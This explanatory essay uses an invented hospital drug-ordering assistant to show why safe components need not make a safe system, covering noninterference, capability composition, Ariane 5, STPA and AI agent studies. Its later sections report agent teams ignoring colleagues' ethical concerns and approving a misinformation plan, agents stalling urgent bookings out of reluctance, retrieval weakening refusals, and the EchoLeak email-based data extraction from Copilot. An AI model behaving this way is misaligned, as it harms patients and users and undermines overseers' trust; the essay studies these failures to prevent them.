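Suppose the hospital keeps copies of its patient records on several servers, and an intruder has a 1% chance of breaking into each one in a year. If all the servers run the same software, a flaw that lets the intruder into one may let them into all. The copies then protect against a disk failure or a fire but do little against this intruder. If each server runs different software and the break-ins are independent, the effect of keeping several copies depends on what the intruder wants.

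| Number of different servers | Chance that an intruder can read the records | Chance that an intruder can stop every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

An intruder can read the records by breaking into one server but must disable all of them to stop the service. Adding different servers therefore makes the service more survivable and the records less confidential. Encrypting every copy and storing the keys elsewhere would help keep the records private, but then nobody could read them if the key store failed. Neumann similarly says that concentrating trust in public-key infrastructure, the services that certify the cryptographic keys of people and machines, makes it an attractive target for attackers who want to shut the system down.

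### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is often the safest response to doubt, but not always. The emergency brake on the University of York's vehicle prevents collisions, but activating it too often is itself a hazard, and an attacker who can trigger it could stop the vehicle in the middle of a junction.

The hospital has the same problem if its assistant halts whenever it is uncertain. When it halts, a doctor writes the order by hand and the drug arrives late. Suppose that 4% of requests are urgent, and that one in 200 urgent drugs that arrive late seriously harms the patient. The hospital compares two settings and gets these invented results per million requests.

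| | Cautious setting | Permissive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Requests halted | 10,000 | 800 |
| Urgent requests halted | 400 | 32 |
| Patients gravely harmed by delay | 2 | 0.16 |
| Dangerous orders reaching the ward | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Both settings meet the hospital's safety requirement of at most one dangerous order in a million. The cautious one seems much safer only because the requirement doesn't count harm from delay. With delay included, the cautious setting would harm about 2.2 patients per million requests and the permissive setting about 1.1, even if every dangerous order gravely harmed a patient. The hospital has counted the delays as a reliability problem, but some of them are also a safety problem. An attacker could increase the harm by planting confusing text in patient records so that the assistant halts more often.

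The hospital can do better than either setting by keeping the cautious one and immediately sending any urgent request that the assistant can't process to the form in the survivability specification. The doctor enters the dose, the dose checker tests it and a pharmacist reviews it within minutes. This works only if the hospital keeps the form ready and has pharmacists available, even in weeks when the language model runs perfectly.

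In such a trade-off, the benefit of caution is also much harder to measure than the drawback. At 500 requests a day, the cautious setting halts about five requests daily and the permissive one fewer than one, so staff will notice the difference within a week. But at the rates in the table, a dangerous order would occur on average about once every six years under the permissive setting and once every 27 years under the cautious one, so a short trial would reveal almost nothing about how many dangerous orders caution prevents. To learn more, the hospital could test both settings on the same set of deliberately difficult requests, although the results wouldn't directly give the rate of dangerous orders in ordinary use.

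### How engineers settle conflicts, and who pays

The best solution is a design that removes the conflict, like the inside handle on the drug store. Hild, McEvilley and Winstead (2021) warn that a design which solves one problem of loss may create another. In *Principles for Trustworthy Design of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a report from the US research organisation MITRE, they say engineers should explicitly consider safety, security and survivability when they compare designs.

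Where a conflict remains, the requirements can depend on circumstances. Neumann's example is a system that may relax certain security requirements under attack to keep responding in time. The hospital could let any doctor open any patient's record in an emergency, provided that the doctor gives a reason and a privacy officer reviews it the next day. The hospital should write this exception into the security requirement that only staff treating a patient may read the record, because otherwise staff will probably share passwords to get around the rule.

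Once a system meets the minimum level for each property, engineers often try to make every remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to be hard to demonstrate for security. Engineers would have to compare the cost of a protection with the risk it removes, and that risk depends on what attackers decide to do.

The work also involves more than one profession. Zhao describes a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which safety and security specialists keep their own methods but exchange information at planned points. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from a working group of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), offers a framework for combining their conclusions in a joint argument because, it notes, little guidance existed on how to structure one. The specialists have to keep exchanging information after installation, since a security patch can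 disrupt a system that has already passed its safety assessment.

The disadvantages of a compromise often fall on people who didn't choose it. If the supplier makes the assistant more cautious, it can advertise fewer dangerous orders, but doctors write more orders by hand and patients wait longer. If the hospital adds servers to avoid interruptions, patients' privacy is at greater risk. Extra work for staff can also create risks for patients. Neumann observes that people often disable security controls because the controls slow a system down, and ward staff with a queue of late orders have a strong reason to do the same.

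## Why assured components do not make an assured system

Suppose a supplier offers the hospital a version of the assistant in which every component has its own certificate. Assessors have tested the record search, the language model, the dose checker and the ordering interface, and the pharmacist is fully qualified. The argument that the hospital still needs to assess the assistant as a whole has three premises.

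1. Evidence about a component holds under assumptions about its surroundings.
2. Joining components changes those surroundings.
3. Some required properties exist only for the whole system.
4. Therefore, evidence about the components alone does not support a claim about the system.

Premises 1 and 2 together explain how sound evidence about a component can stop applying once engineers install it. Premise 3 supports the conclusion by itself, because a system could lack a required property even if all the component evidence still applied. The hospital still needs the component evidence, but it also needs evidence about how the components work together.

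### A child who weighs 66 pounds

The earlier mix-up of pounds and kilograms came from a programming mistake in the record search. A similar overdose can happen even when every component meets its specification. Suppose the search only has to return the number in the patient's weight field, and the clinic that uses pounds refers a child who weighs 66 pounds (30 kg). At 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, the correct dose is 450 mg.

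| Component | Specification | What it does for this child |
|---|---|---|
| Record search | Return the number in the weight field | Returns 66 |
| Language model | Take a weight in kilograms and draft 15 mg per kilogram | Drafts 990 mg |
| Dose checker | Pass a dose of at most 15 mg per kilogram and at most 1,000 mg in total | Passes 990 mg |
| Ordering interface | Display the draft and the weight behind it | Displays 990 mg and 66 |
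| Pharmacist | Check the drug, the allergies and the dose for the displayed weight | Signs the order |

The dose is 2.2 times too high. The dose checker can't catch the mistake because it uses the same wrong number as the language model.

Testing each component separately wouldn't have revealed the problem. The search's testers compared its results with the stored records and found that they matched. The language model's testers gave it weights in kilograms and got correct doses. Both test reports are accurate, but nobody specified the unit of the weight that the search passes to the language model.

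Repairing the components separately can cause a new error. The search team could convert the clinic's weights to kilograms before passing them on. If the language model's team independently adds a conversion for patients from that clinic, the child's weight changes from 66 to 30 and then to 13.6. The assistant then drafts a dose of about 200 mg, less than half the correct amount, although either repair would have worked alone.

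### Assumptions about the surroundings

Every test takes place under particular conditions, and every proof starts from assumptions. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, describes how Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport build such assumptions into a specification. The specification permits the behaviour that the designers want, and also any behaviour once the component's environment violates the restrictions on its input. The language model would meet such a specification even when it turns 66 into 990 mg, because its input was supposed to be in kilograms.

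Designers could try to avoid such assumptions by making each component handle any input. The dose checker could then reject a weight of 900 or one containing letters. But 66 is a believable weight in either unit, so the checker can't determine from the number alone which unit the clinic meant.

Other assumptions concern threats, and Neumann considers these almost always incomplete. He gives the example of Paul Kocher, who showed that an attacker could work out a smart card's secret keys from the electrical power the card used. A proof that the card's encryption was mathematically sound could have been correct and still not have ruled out this attack.

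Neumann's column in Communications of the ACM describes a similar case. Researchers had proved that the instruction set of an experimental processor, CHERI-Arm Morello, satisfied several critical security properties. In 2022 it was still unresolved whether the manufactured chips did what the instruction set specified and nothing else.

### What changes when engineers join components

A component tested alone runs in surroundings the testers provide, but in the finished system its surroundings are mostly the other components. Neumann quotes Cem Kaner, who in 2002 installed a security patch for Windows 2000 along with the recommended drivers. Kaner's modem then stopped working, and the screen display was faulty until Kaner reloaded the display driver. The modem was the same device, but the software around it had changed.

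Premise 2 is too strong, however, if it means that joining components always invalidates the evidence about them. If two components share no data, equipment or users, each should behave as it did alone. Neumann accepts that a combination need not be less trustworthy than its parts if they are suitably independent or isolated. Evidence can also carry over when testers have used the same kinds of input that the component will receive in service.

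Joining components may change their surroundings in ways that matter, and evidence about each component alone can't rule this out. Saying that a component is isolated from the others is also a claim about the whole system. Neumann discusses designs in which a small central program, the kernel, keeps secret and public information apart so that the software above it doesn't have to. These designs assume that nobody can subvert or bypass the kernel. Neumann calls this assumption totally unrealistic for conventional operating systems, because attackers can easily subvert the system underneath.

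### Properties of the whole

An emergent property has meaning for the whole system and can't be found by examining each component separately. The limit of one dangerous order in a million is an example. Neither the record search nor the dose checker orders medicines, so neither has a rate of dangerous orders.

Deadlock, in which two programs are stuck waiting for each other, is another emergent property. Neumann's column describes THE, Edsger Dijkstra's operating system from the 1960s, whose software was arranged in layers. Dijkstra gave a conceptual proof that a deadlock could never occur between layers. Years later, someone found a deadlock within a single layer. Analysis can therefore establish an emergent property, but only for the interactions it covers.

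Some properties belong to a whole system but can still be calculated from its parts. The weight of a loaded lorry, for example, is the sum of the weights of its parts. If all emergent properties were like this, component evidence would be enough to assure a system once someone had done the calculation.

The hospital can't calculate its safety figure from its components' error rates alone. Suppose one in 1,000 of the language model's drafts is dangerous, and that in separate tests the dose checker and pharmacist together missed one dangerous draft in 1,000. A million requests would produce 1,000 dangerous drafts. If these contain only mistakes that the checks always catch, none will reach the ward. If they all come from weights in the wrong unit, which the checks may miss, all 1,000 could.

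### How secure systems can leak when connected

Mathematicians can show exactly how a system can lack a security property called noninterference even when all its parts have it. Noninterference applies to systems that handle both secret and public information, and it requires that secret inputs leave public outputs unchanged. In a hospital, for example, if a psychiatric note is secret and a corridor screen is public, the note must not affect what the screen shows.

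Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference for deterministic systems, whose outputs follow entirely from their inputs. A system satisfies noninterference if deleting the secret inputs from any sequence of inputs leaves the public outputs unchanged.

Many systems are nondeterministic, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different outputs. Daryl McCullough extended the definition to cover them, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, explain the extension using traces, which are records of the events in possible runs. If secret inputs are added to or removed from a trace, changing only the secret outputs must be enough to produce another possible trace. An observer who sees only public events then can't rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

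McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, examined what happens when engineers connect such systems. The combined system may lack the extended form of noninterference even if each component has it. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report for the US Air Force that McCullough co-wrote, gives a short counterexample. The counterexample uses a closely related property, deducibility security, which requires every possible public observation to be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

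1. System A receives and sends secret messages. At some point it sends the public message "stop". It then announces "odd" or "even", according to how many secret messages it had received and sent before "stop".
2. A is secure alone. It can send an extra secret message at any time before "stop", which changes an odd total to an even one or the reverse. The announcement therefore reveals nothing about how many secret messages A received.
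3. System B works in the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it. B is also secure alone.
4. An engineer connects the two so that each receives the other's secret messages and B receives "stop" from A. Every secret message between them now adds one to both totals.
5. If no secret message arrives from outside, the totals are equal and the announcements match. If one arrives at A, A's total is one higher than B's and the announcements differ.

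| Messages between A and B | Outside messages to A | Outside messages to B | A announces | B announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Odd | Odd |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Even | Even |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Even | Odd |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | Even | Odd |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Even | Even |

Anyone who hears two different announcements knows that at least one secret message has come from outside. When A and B worked alone, extra messages concealed this, but now those messages change both totals equally and can't hide the difference.

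This example leaks very little, but Brackin and colleagues note that engineers can combine slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one. McLean analyses another of McCullough's examples, in which two systems also pass secret messages back and forth. Each can publicly announce that it has nothing to cancel only when it has no secret message left to process. On its own, a system that works fast enough makes the announcement half the time whatever the secret users do, so it leaks nothing. Once the two are connected, a message that one finishes processing goes straight to the other. They both make the announcement together a quarter of the time when there are no secret messages, but never when one is circulating. McLean calculates that the connected pair can leak about 0.17 bits of information per symbol.

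McCullough's result still allows some combinations of secure systems to be secure. McLean attributes the failure to feedback, in which each system's output affects the other's input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback. They also showed how to connect systems with feedback while preserving noninterference.

Another solution is to require more of each component. In the first example, B has no time to send a covering message if "stop" arrives immediately after a secret input. A stronger property called restrictiveness rules this out by requiring a system to respond to a public input in the same way whether or not a secret input came just before it. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) showed that connecting restrictive systems produces a restrictive system. For the deterministic machines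 that Goguen and Meseguer considered, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same, so the problem doesn't arise there.

### Properties of one run and of many

Noninterference is hard to preserve because it is a property of a system's whole set of possible runs rather than of each run alone. A rule such as "no dose exceeds 1,000 mg" is easier to preserve because an inspector can check the record of each run separately. If every possible run obeys the rule, the remaining runs will still obey it after a designer makes some runs impossible.

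Secrecy depends on which other outputs a system could have produced. Suppose the corridor screen lists the day's patients by number, and the program may put them in any order. A programmer then changes it so that psychiatric patients always come first. Every list the screen now shows was also possible before, but visitors who know about the change can guess which patients are psychiatric because the other orders are no longer possible.

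McLean gives a general proof that noninterference can't be a rule about single runs. A system that can produce every combination of secret inputs and public outputs is secure, because any output could have accompanied any input. If noninterference were a rule about single runs, it would have to permit every run of this system. It would then also permit a second system that produces only the runs in which the public output repeats the secret input, even though that system publishes its secrets.

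Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider use the term "hyperproperties" for properties of sets of traces. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* points out that the usual way of refining a design, by narrowing its possible behaviours, can make a secure system insecure.

Connecting two systems, A and B, also removes runs, because the only runs left are those in which the messages one system sends match the messages the other receives. With feedback, this must hold in both directions, which removes some of the runs that made a secret input undetectable. Abadi and Lamport give a principle for deducing from component specifications whether a combined system meets its own specification, but McLean shows that it doesn't apply to these security properties, because it covers only properties that can be checked one run at a time.

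Some properties unrelated to secrecy are also outside its scope. Abadi and Lamport give the example of average response time over all possible runs, although they note that an average over one long run is a reasonable approximation. The hospital's limit of one dangerous order in a million is similar, because nobody can tell from a single order whether the assistant meets it.

### Spera's theorem about capabilities

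*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to carry out tasks. The paper represents an agent by its set of capabilities, such as searching for flights or reading a customer's profile. A dependency is a rule that certain capabilities together make another one available. The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is every capability an agent starting with *A* can eventually reach. *A* is safe if cl(*A*) contains no forbidden capability.

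Spera's central theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. The proof uses three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*. Only *f* is forbidden, and the only dependency is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together make *f* available.

1. An agent that has only *u*₁ can't use the dependency, so cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}. This agent is safe.
2. For the same reason, cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, and an agent that has only *u*₂ is safe.
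3. Together the agents have both prerequisites, so cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}. The pair is unsafe.

In the hospital, one agent might look up diagnoses by bed number, and another might look up patients' names by bed number. Neither alone can find a named patient's diagnosis, but together they can.

This failure can occur only when a capability depends on at least two others jointly. If every capability needed only one other, anything two agents could reach together, one of them could already reach alone. Engineers who diagram their system as one-to-one dependencies would therefore miss the danger, unless they added an artificial node to represent the combination.

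Spera examined 900 traces of tool use from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench, and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

Spera states that these figures show how common joint dependencies are, not that any safety incident occurred. A joint dependency can be harmless, as when booking a trip requires both a price and a visa check. The count depends on how Spera identified the dependencies. For ToolBench, a program inferred them from the traces, and two people checked a 10% sample with substantial agreement. TaskBench supplied its own dependency labels. The paper describes two further collections, AgentBench and Gorilla, but lists their results as pending.

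The theorem has limits that Spera mostly acknowledges. The counterexample is deliberately minimal, and researchers already knew of the same mathematical effect in systems of logical rules and in Petri nets, a standard way of modelling processes. Security specialists had also studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. Spera's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents and work out methods for checking them. A provisional patent covers those methods.

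Spera also claims that better component design can't repair the failure. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it proves only that some safe sets become unsafe when combined. The hospital could prevent the disclosure of diagnoses by removing bed numbers from one agent's results, but nobody would see the need for this by examining that agent alone.

The model also misses an important kind of danger, which comes from a lack of protection. It treats every subset of a safe set of capabilities as safe, so removing a capability can never cause harm, but removing the dose checker from the assistant plainly could. Spera's method therefore applies to dangers that come from what agents can do together.

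### Would complete specifications solve the problem?

A strong objection to this argument is that all these examples depend on missing information. If the search's specification listed its unit as pounds and the language model's listed kilograms, anyone comparing them would notice the conflict. With complete specifications of the parts and their interactions, engineers could in principle work out everything about the system.

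The formal results support this objection. The proof that A and B leak when connected uses only a full description of A, B and their connections. In Spera's model, a computer given all the dependencies can quickly calculate what a group of agents can reach. With *n* capabilities, *m* dependencies and at most *k* prerequisites per dependency, the time grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. Finding every minimal dangerous combination in advance can be much harder.

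But the objection doesn't defeat the conclusion, which is about evidence from components alone. A full description of A and B contains far more than two certificates stating that each is secure. Two systems that leak when connected would have the same certificates as two that don't. Someone still has to use the descriptions to analyse the connected system. Engineers can make this analysis easier by writing contracts that state what each component needs from the others and what it provides.

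Complete specifications are also hard to get. Neumann thinks that trying to list everything that must not happen is almost always futile, although checklists of known threats are useful. In Spera's model, the result is only as good as the list of dependencies. If nobody has noticed that bed numbers link diagnoses to names, the calculation will wrongly classify the two agents as safe together. It is still an open question how much data a program would need to learn dependencies reliably from traces.

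Neumann's long-term goal is a chain of proofs from the hardware through the operating system to the requirements of the whole system, with the assumptions stated. An early design called PSOS had seven layers of hardware and nine of software, each formally specified so that its proof could build on those for the layers below. In 2022 Neumann still regarded a complete chain as a goal for the future, and as unsuitable for most existing systems. Proofs also can't supply a requirement that everybody forgot, however easy they become to produce.

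Two components of the hospital's assistant, the language model and the pharmacist, are especially difficult to specify. Nobody wrote down what the model should produce for every possible request, and Neumann considers systems based on neural networks difficult to evaluate for all circumstances. The pharmacist has written procedures, but they don't describe everything a tired person may do at the end of a shift. For this assistant, the objection describes an ideal that the hospital can approach by specifying units, formats and limits, but it will still need to test the components together.

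### Accidents without a failed component

Large accidents can follow the same pattern as the case of the 66-pound child. Bloomfield and Rushby define "system failures" as failures caused by unanticipated interactions among components that are working correctly. They consider many of the worst recent failures to be system failures, or mixtures in which one component's fault sets off a system failure. Their examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the 2008 banking collapse and the explosion of the European rocket Ariane 5.

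On its first flight, in June 1996, Ariane 5 carried a navigation unit reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. The number always fitted on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster and the number became too large. The unit treated this as an equipment fault and shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data from the navigation unit as flight data and turned the engine nozzles sharply. The rocket broke apart about 40 seconds into the launch.

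The evidence from Ariane 4 was good evidence that the navigation unit worked on that rocket. But it depended on an assumption about the rocket's speed that was no longer true when engineers reused the unit in Ariane 5.

The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her account, an accident happens when nothing in the system enforces a condition that safety requires, whether or not any component has failed. For Ariane 5, one such condition was that the main computer should steer only by genuine flight data. For the hospital, it is that every weight used to calculate a dose must be in kilograms. Engineers can use her method, STPA, to identify these conditions before an accident, and then make sure that some person or device enforces each one.

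The sociologist Charles Perrow was less optimistic. In *Normal Accidents*, he argued that some systems are so complex that nobody can foresee all their interactions, and so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from how the systems are built. They often begin with several small failures that would be harmless separately, whereas Leveson's account also covers accidents in which nothing fails. But complexity and tight coupling don't determine how often accidents will happen, since airliners have both and very rarely crash.

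The people who tested Ariane's navigation software and the hospital's record search checked whether each component met its specification, and each one did. After any accident, someone can still say that a component failed. The navigation software should have been able to handle a larger number, and the record search should have returned a unit with each weight. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the specifications themselves were faulty. This description is reasonable, but it wouldn't have helped the testers, because they were testing against those specifications.

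Component failures still matter, especially in systems that use AI. Bloomfield and Rushby focus on them because they consider current AI components unreliable enough to be a significant source of system failure.

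## Failures of AI systems whose parts passed their checks

The Ariane 5 investigators had to work backwards from a single accident, but researchers who study AI systems can run the same system hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time. Some remove a part and measure how much worse the system performs. Others keep the language model fixed and change what surrounds it.

### Removing one layer at a time

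*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, reports what happened when one layer was removed from an assistant that interprets regulations. The complete assistant used a fine-tuned language model, retrieved relevant documents, passed long chains of reasoning to software tools and had several AI agents audit the results. It answered 87.4% of 300 test questions correctly (95% confidence interval 83.2% to 90.7%).

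| Layer removed | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Passing long reasoning to tools | 25 |
| Document retrieval | 18 |
| Fine-tuning | 15 |
| Audit by several agents | 12 |

Guo concludes that the layers are jointly necessary. The figures suggest that each layer helps, but they are weak evidence that the layers affect one another. The four losses total 70 points, and Guo puts the loss from removing everything at "70+", which is about what you would expect if each layer contributed independently. Removing two layers together and comparing the loss with the sum of their separate losses would test for interactions. No layer had its own pass mark either, so the experiment can't show that good layers can make a bad system.

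Guo's attempt to calculate a system's reliability from its parts is more revealing. The thesis derives an upper limit of (1 − ε)ⁿ × q^(n(1 − η)) on the reliability of reasoning and retrieval together. Here *n* is the number of reasoning steps, ε is the chance of a mistake at each step, *q* is the quality of retrieval, and η is the share of retrieved information that the model can carry through a step. With 12 steps, a 3% error rate, *q* = 0.8 and η = 0.7, the limit is 31.1%, about 56 percentage points below what the full assistant achieved. Guo attributes the difference to the other layers and to interactions, but has no theorem that covers all of them.

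Guo also tried and failed to derive a joint guarantee for fine-tuning and retrieval. One obstacle is that fine-tuning can change which documents the system retrieves if the same model helps select them. Tests of the search run with the original model may then no longer apply, even though nobody has changed the search itself.

### Safe models with harmless documents

The hospital's assistant also retrieves patient records and gives them to its language model. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested how retrieval affects whether models refuse harmful requests. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had selected for each question. An automated judge classified the answers.

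Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions on its own and to 9.2% when given the paragraphs. About 95% of the sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answer, yet even with harmless sets the rate was 7.9%. In some cases the model used harmless information in a harmful way, and in others it added knowledge of its own that it had withheld when working alone. The effect varied widely between models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 0.3% to only 0.7% with harmless paragraphs.

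In this experiment the search program decided which documents each model saw, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. Every model was least safe when the documents included the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, three models were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. One was slightly less safe, and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly less safe. Every model gave the fewest unsafe answers with unrelated documents, so the extra length of the text can't explain the drop in safety by itself.

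The first result therefore holds for some models but not others. Most of the models in both studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so neither study can show how large the effect is in the best current ones. But a supplier who has tested a model's refusals only without documents has not tested the system the hospital will use.

### One agent or many

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of agents that all used the same model. They note that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people could misuse combinations of separately safe models. In the new experiments, the teams were doing business tasks and nobody was attacking the system.

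Ten of the 12 tasks asked for consultants' proposals and were modelled on real cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. In the other two, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each task set a business goal against an ethical one. In the sepsis task, treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a program could save money by missing cases.

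The main experiments used Claude models, which Anthropic had trained to follow its published principles. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than a single agent on the business goals and worse on ethics. The researchers then repeated the experiments with the newer Opus 4.5. The table gives the team's ethics score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
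|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendation | −0.14 | −0.14 |

Single agents refused more consultancy tasks than teams did, but with Opus 4.1, refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap on those tasks. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers divided each task into narrow pieces, and agents working on a piece such as a financial projection ignored ethical limits that nobody had written into their instructions. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. Review didn't help much. In one run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

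Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict, so their results don't measure how often teams go wrong in ordinary work. For two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, they also found no consistent gap between working alone and working in a team. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both settings.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested newer models in settings that included a simulated clinic. Patients with urgent problems call the clinic when it has no free appointments. To fit one in, an agent must move a routine patient's appointment to another time. Either a single agent, the coordinator, handles every caller, or each caller has a separate agent and the 17 to 52 agents can message one another. An attempt succeeds only if the urgent patient gets an appointment by the deadline and the displaced patient gets a new one.

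| Success rate over 24 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| Team | 70.5% | 65.3% |
| Team with better instructions | 95.3% | 91.8% |

The researchers chose requests they considered within the models' abilities. Part of the difficulty was that information about a patient could arrive in several calls. When it did, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 92.6% of the time as a coordinator and 56.9% as a team. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 96.8% and 92.8%.

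However, missing information doesn't explain all the failures. In the scenarios with scattered facts, for 80% of the urgent patients whom the team failed, at least one Opus 5 agent had learned everything relevant. Many agents offered a later day because they were reluctant to displace anyone. In directly comparable runs, Opus 5 teams even did better when they could not send messages, with a success rate of 81.0% rather than 69.5%.

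The better instructions told agents to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from relatives and other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The teams then outperformed the original coordinators. A team's poor result may therefore come from incomplete instructions rather than an inherent drawback of using many agents.

Teams of agents sometimes do better than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. Compared with a single agent, teams performed up to 80.8% better on financial analysis but up to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depended on the last. Mistakes multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose members worked independently, but only 4.4 times in teams with a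 central agent that checked the work. The paper's statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it picked the best arrangement in 87% of new cases. The study measured success at tasks, so a high score doesn't mean that a team was safe.

Small differences may also be due to chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) reports that set-ups that should have been equivalent differed by −3 to +18 percentage points across two rounds of a customer-service test. A single trial of the clinic could easily produce Sonnet 5's nine-point gap by chance, but Paliskara and colleagues normally ran each scenario 20 times, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

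### Finding hazards before they cause harm

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together, set up as they will be in service, over many rounds, because some failures take time to develop. Such tests are expensive, and the testers still have to decide which situations to include. Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helps them decide, and engineers can begin it before they have built anything.

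*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out four steps, which the hospital could apply to its assistant as follows.

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the system boundary. One loss is the death of a patient, and one hazard is a signed order for an overdose.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what each command acts on, and what information comes back. The dose checker controls drafts by blocking them, and the pharmacist controls orders by signing or rejecting them.
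3. For each command, look for unsafe control actions. These are ways in which giving the command, or failing to give it, would lead to a hazard under the worst conditions.
4. Work out loss scenarios, meaning the reasons why each unsafe action might happen or why a correct command might have no effect.

In step 3, the engineers consider every command under the same four headings. For the dose checker's command to block a draft, they might write this.

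| Type of unsafe action | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | The checker passes an overdose because the patient's weight is in pounds |
| It gives the command when it shouldn't | The checker blocks a correct dose that the patient needs urgently |
| It gives the command too late or in the wrong order | The block arrives after the pharmacist has signed |
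| It applies the command for too long or too short a time | The patient's orders stay blocked after staff have corrected the weight |

None of these entries depends on anything being broken. In the first, the checker works perfectly, but its representation of the patient is wrong. Leveson calls this kind of representation, whether right or wrong, a process model, and step 4 requires the engineers to find out how it could become wrong.

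Mylius applied the method to a published outline of a safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company. The analysis identified possible causes of failure that a test of the agent would miss. Staff might notice a serious problem but delay shutting the agent down because of commercial pressure, or because the security team lacked the authority to insist. A safeguard might fail unnoticed because there was no way to confirm that a command had taken effect. The design might also rely too heavily on a human checker's judgement.

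This is modest evidence for STPA. The outline was not meant to be exhaustive, so almost any careful reader could have added to it. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Nobody tested whether the scenarios occur in a real company. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can show the hospital how a dangerous order might reach the ward, but not whether this would happen less than once in a million times. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. The defects they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the company had known of them earlier, though that judgement was made with hindsight.

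### Three incidents

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated the taxi and had California's permission to run its vehicles without a safety driver. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the taxi's front wheel ran over the woman and the vehicle stopped with her underneath. A split second later it began to pull over, a manoeuvre intended to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

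The Cruise robotaxi's software had classified the collision as a side impact. Leaving the traffic lane is usually sensible after an ordinary side impact, and a test of the manoeuvre on an empty track would have found nothing wrong. The manoeuvre was safe only if other software recognised when not to use it. Remote staff connected to the vehicle only after it had started moving again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that waiting for them to confirm that it was safe to move would have avoided the dragging.

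The second incident involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and files. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described a flaw in Copilot, which it named EchoLeak. Copilot had permission to read messages from outside the worker's company, to read internal documents and to include outside content in its answers. Each permission had an ordinary use, but the researchers showed that together they could let a stranger use an email to extract confidential information. Microsoft corrected the flaw and said that no customer had been affected. The case has the same form as that of the two hospital agents that could together match a diagnosis to a name. But it was a demonstration by researchers, so it can't show how often such leaks happen.

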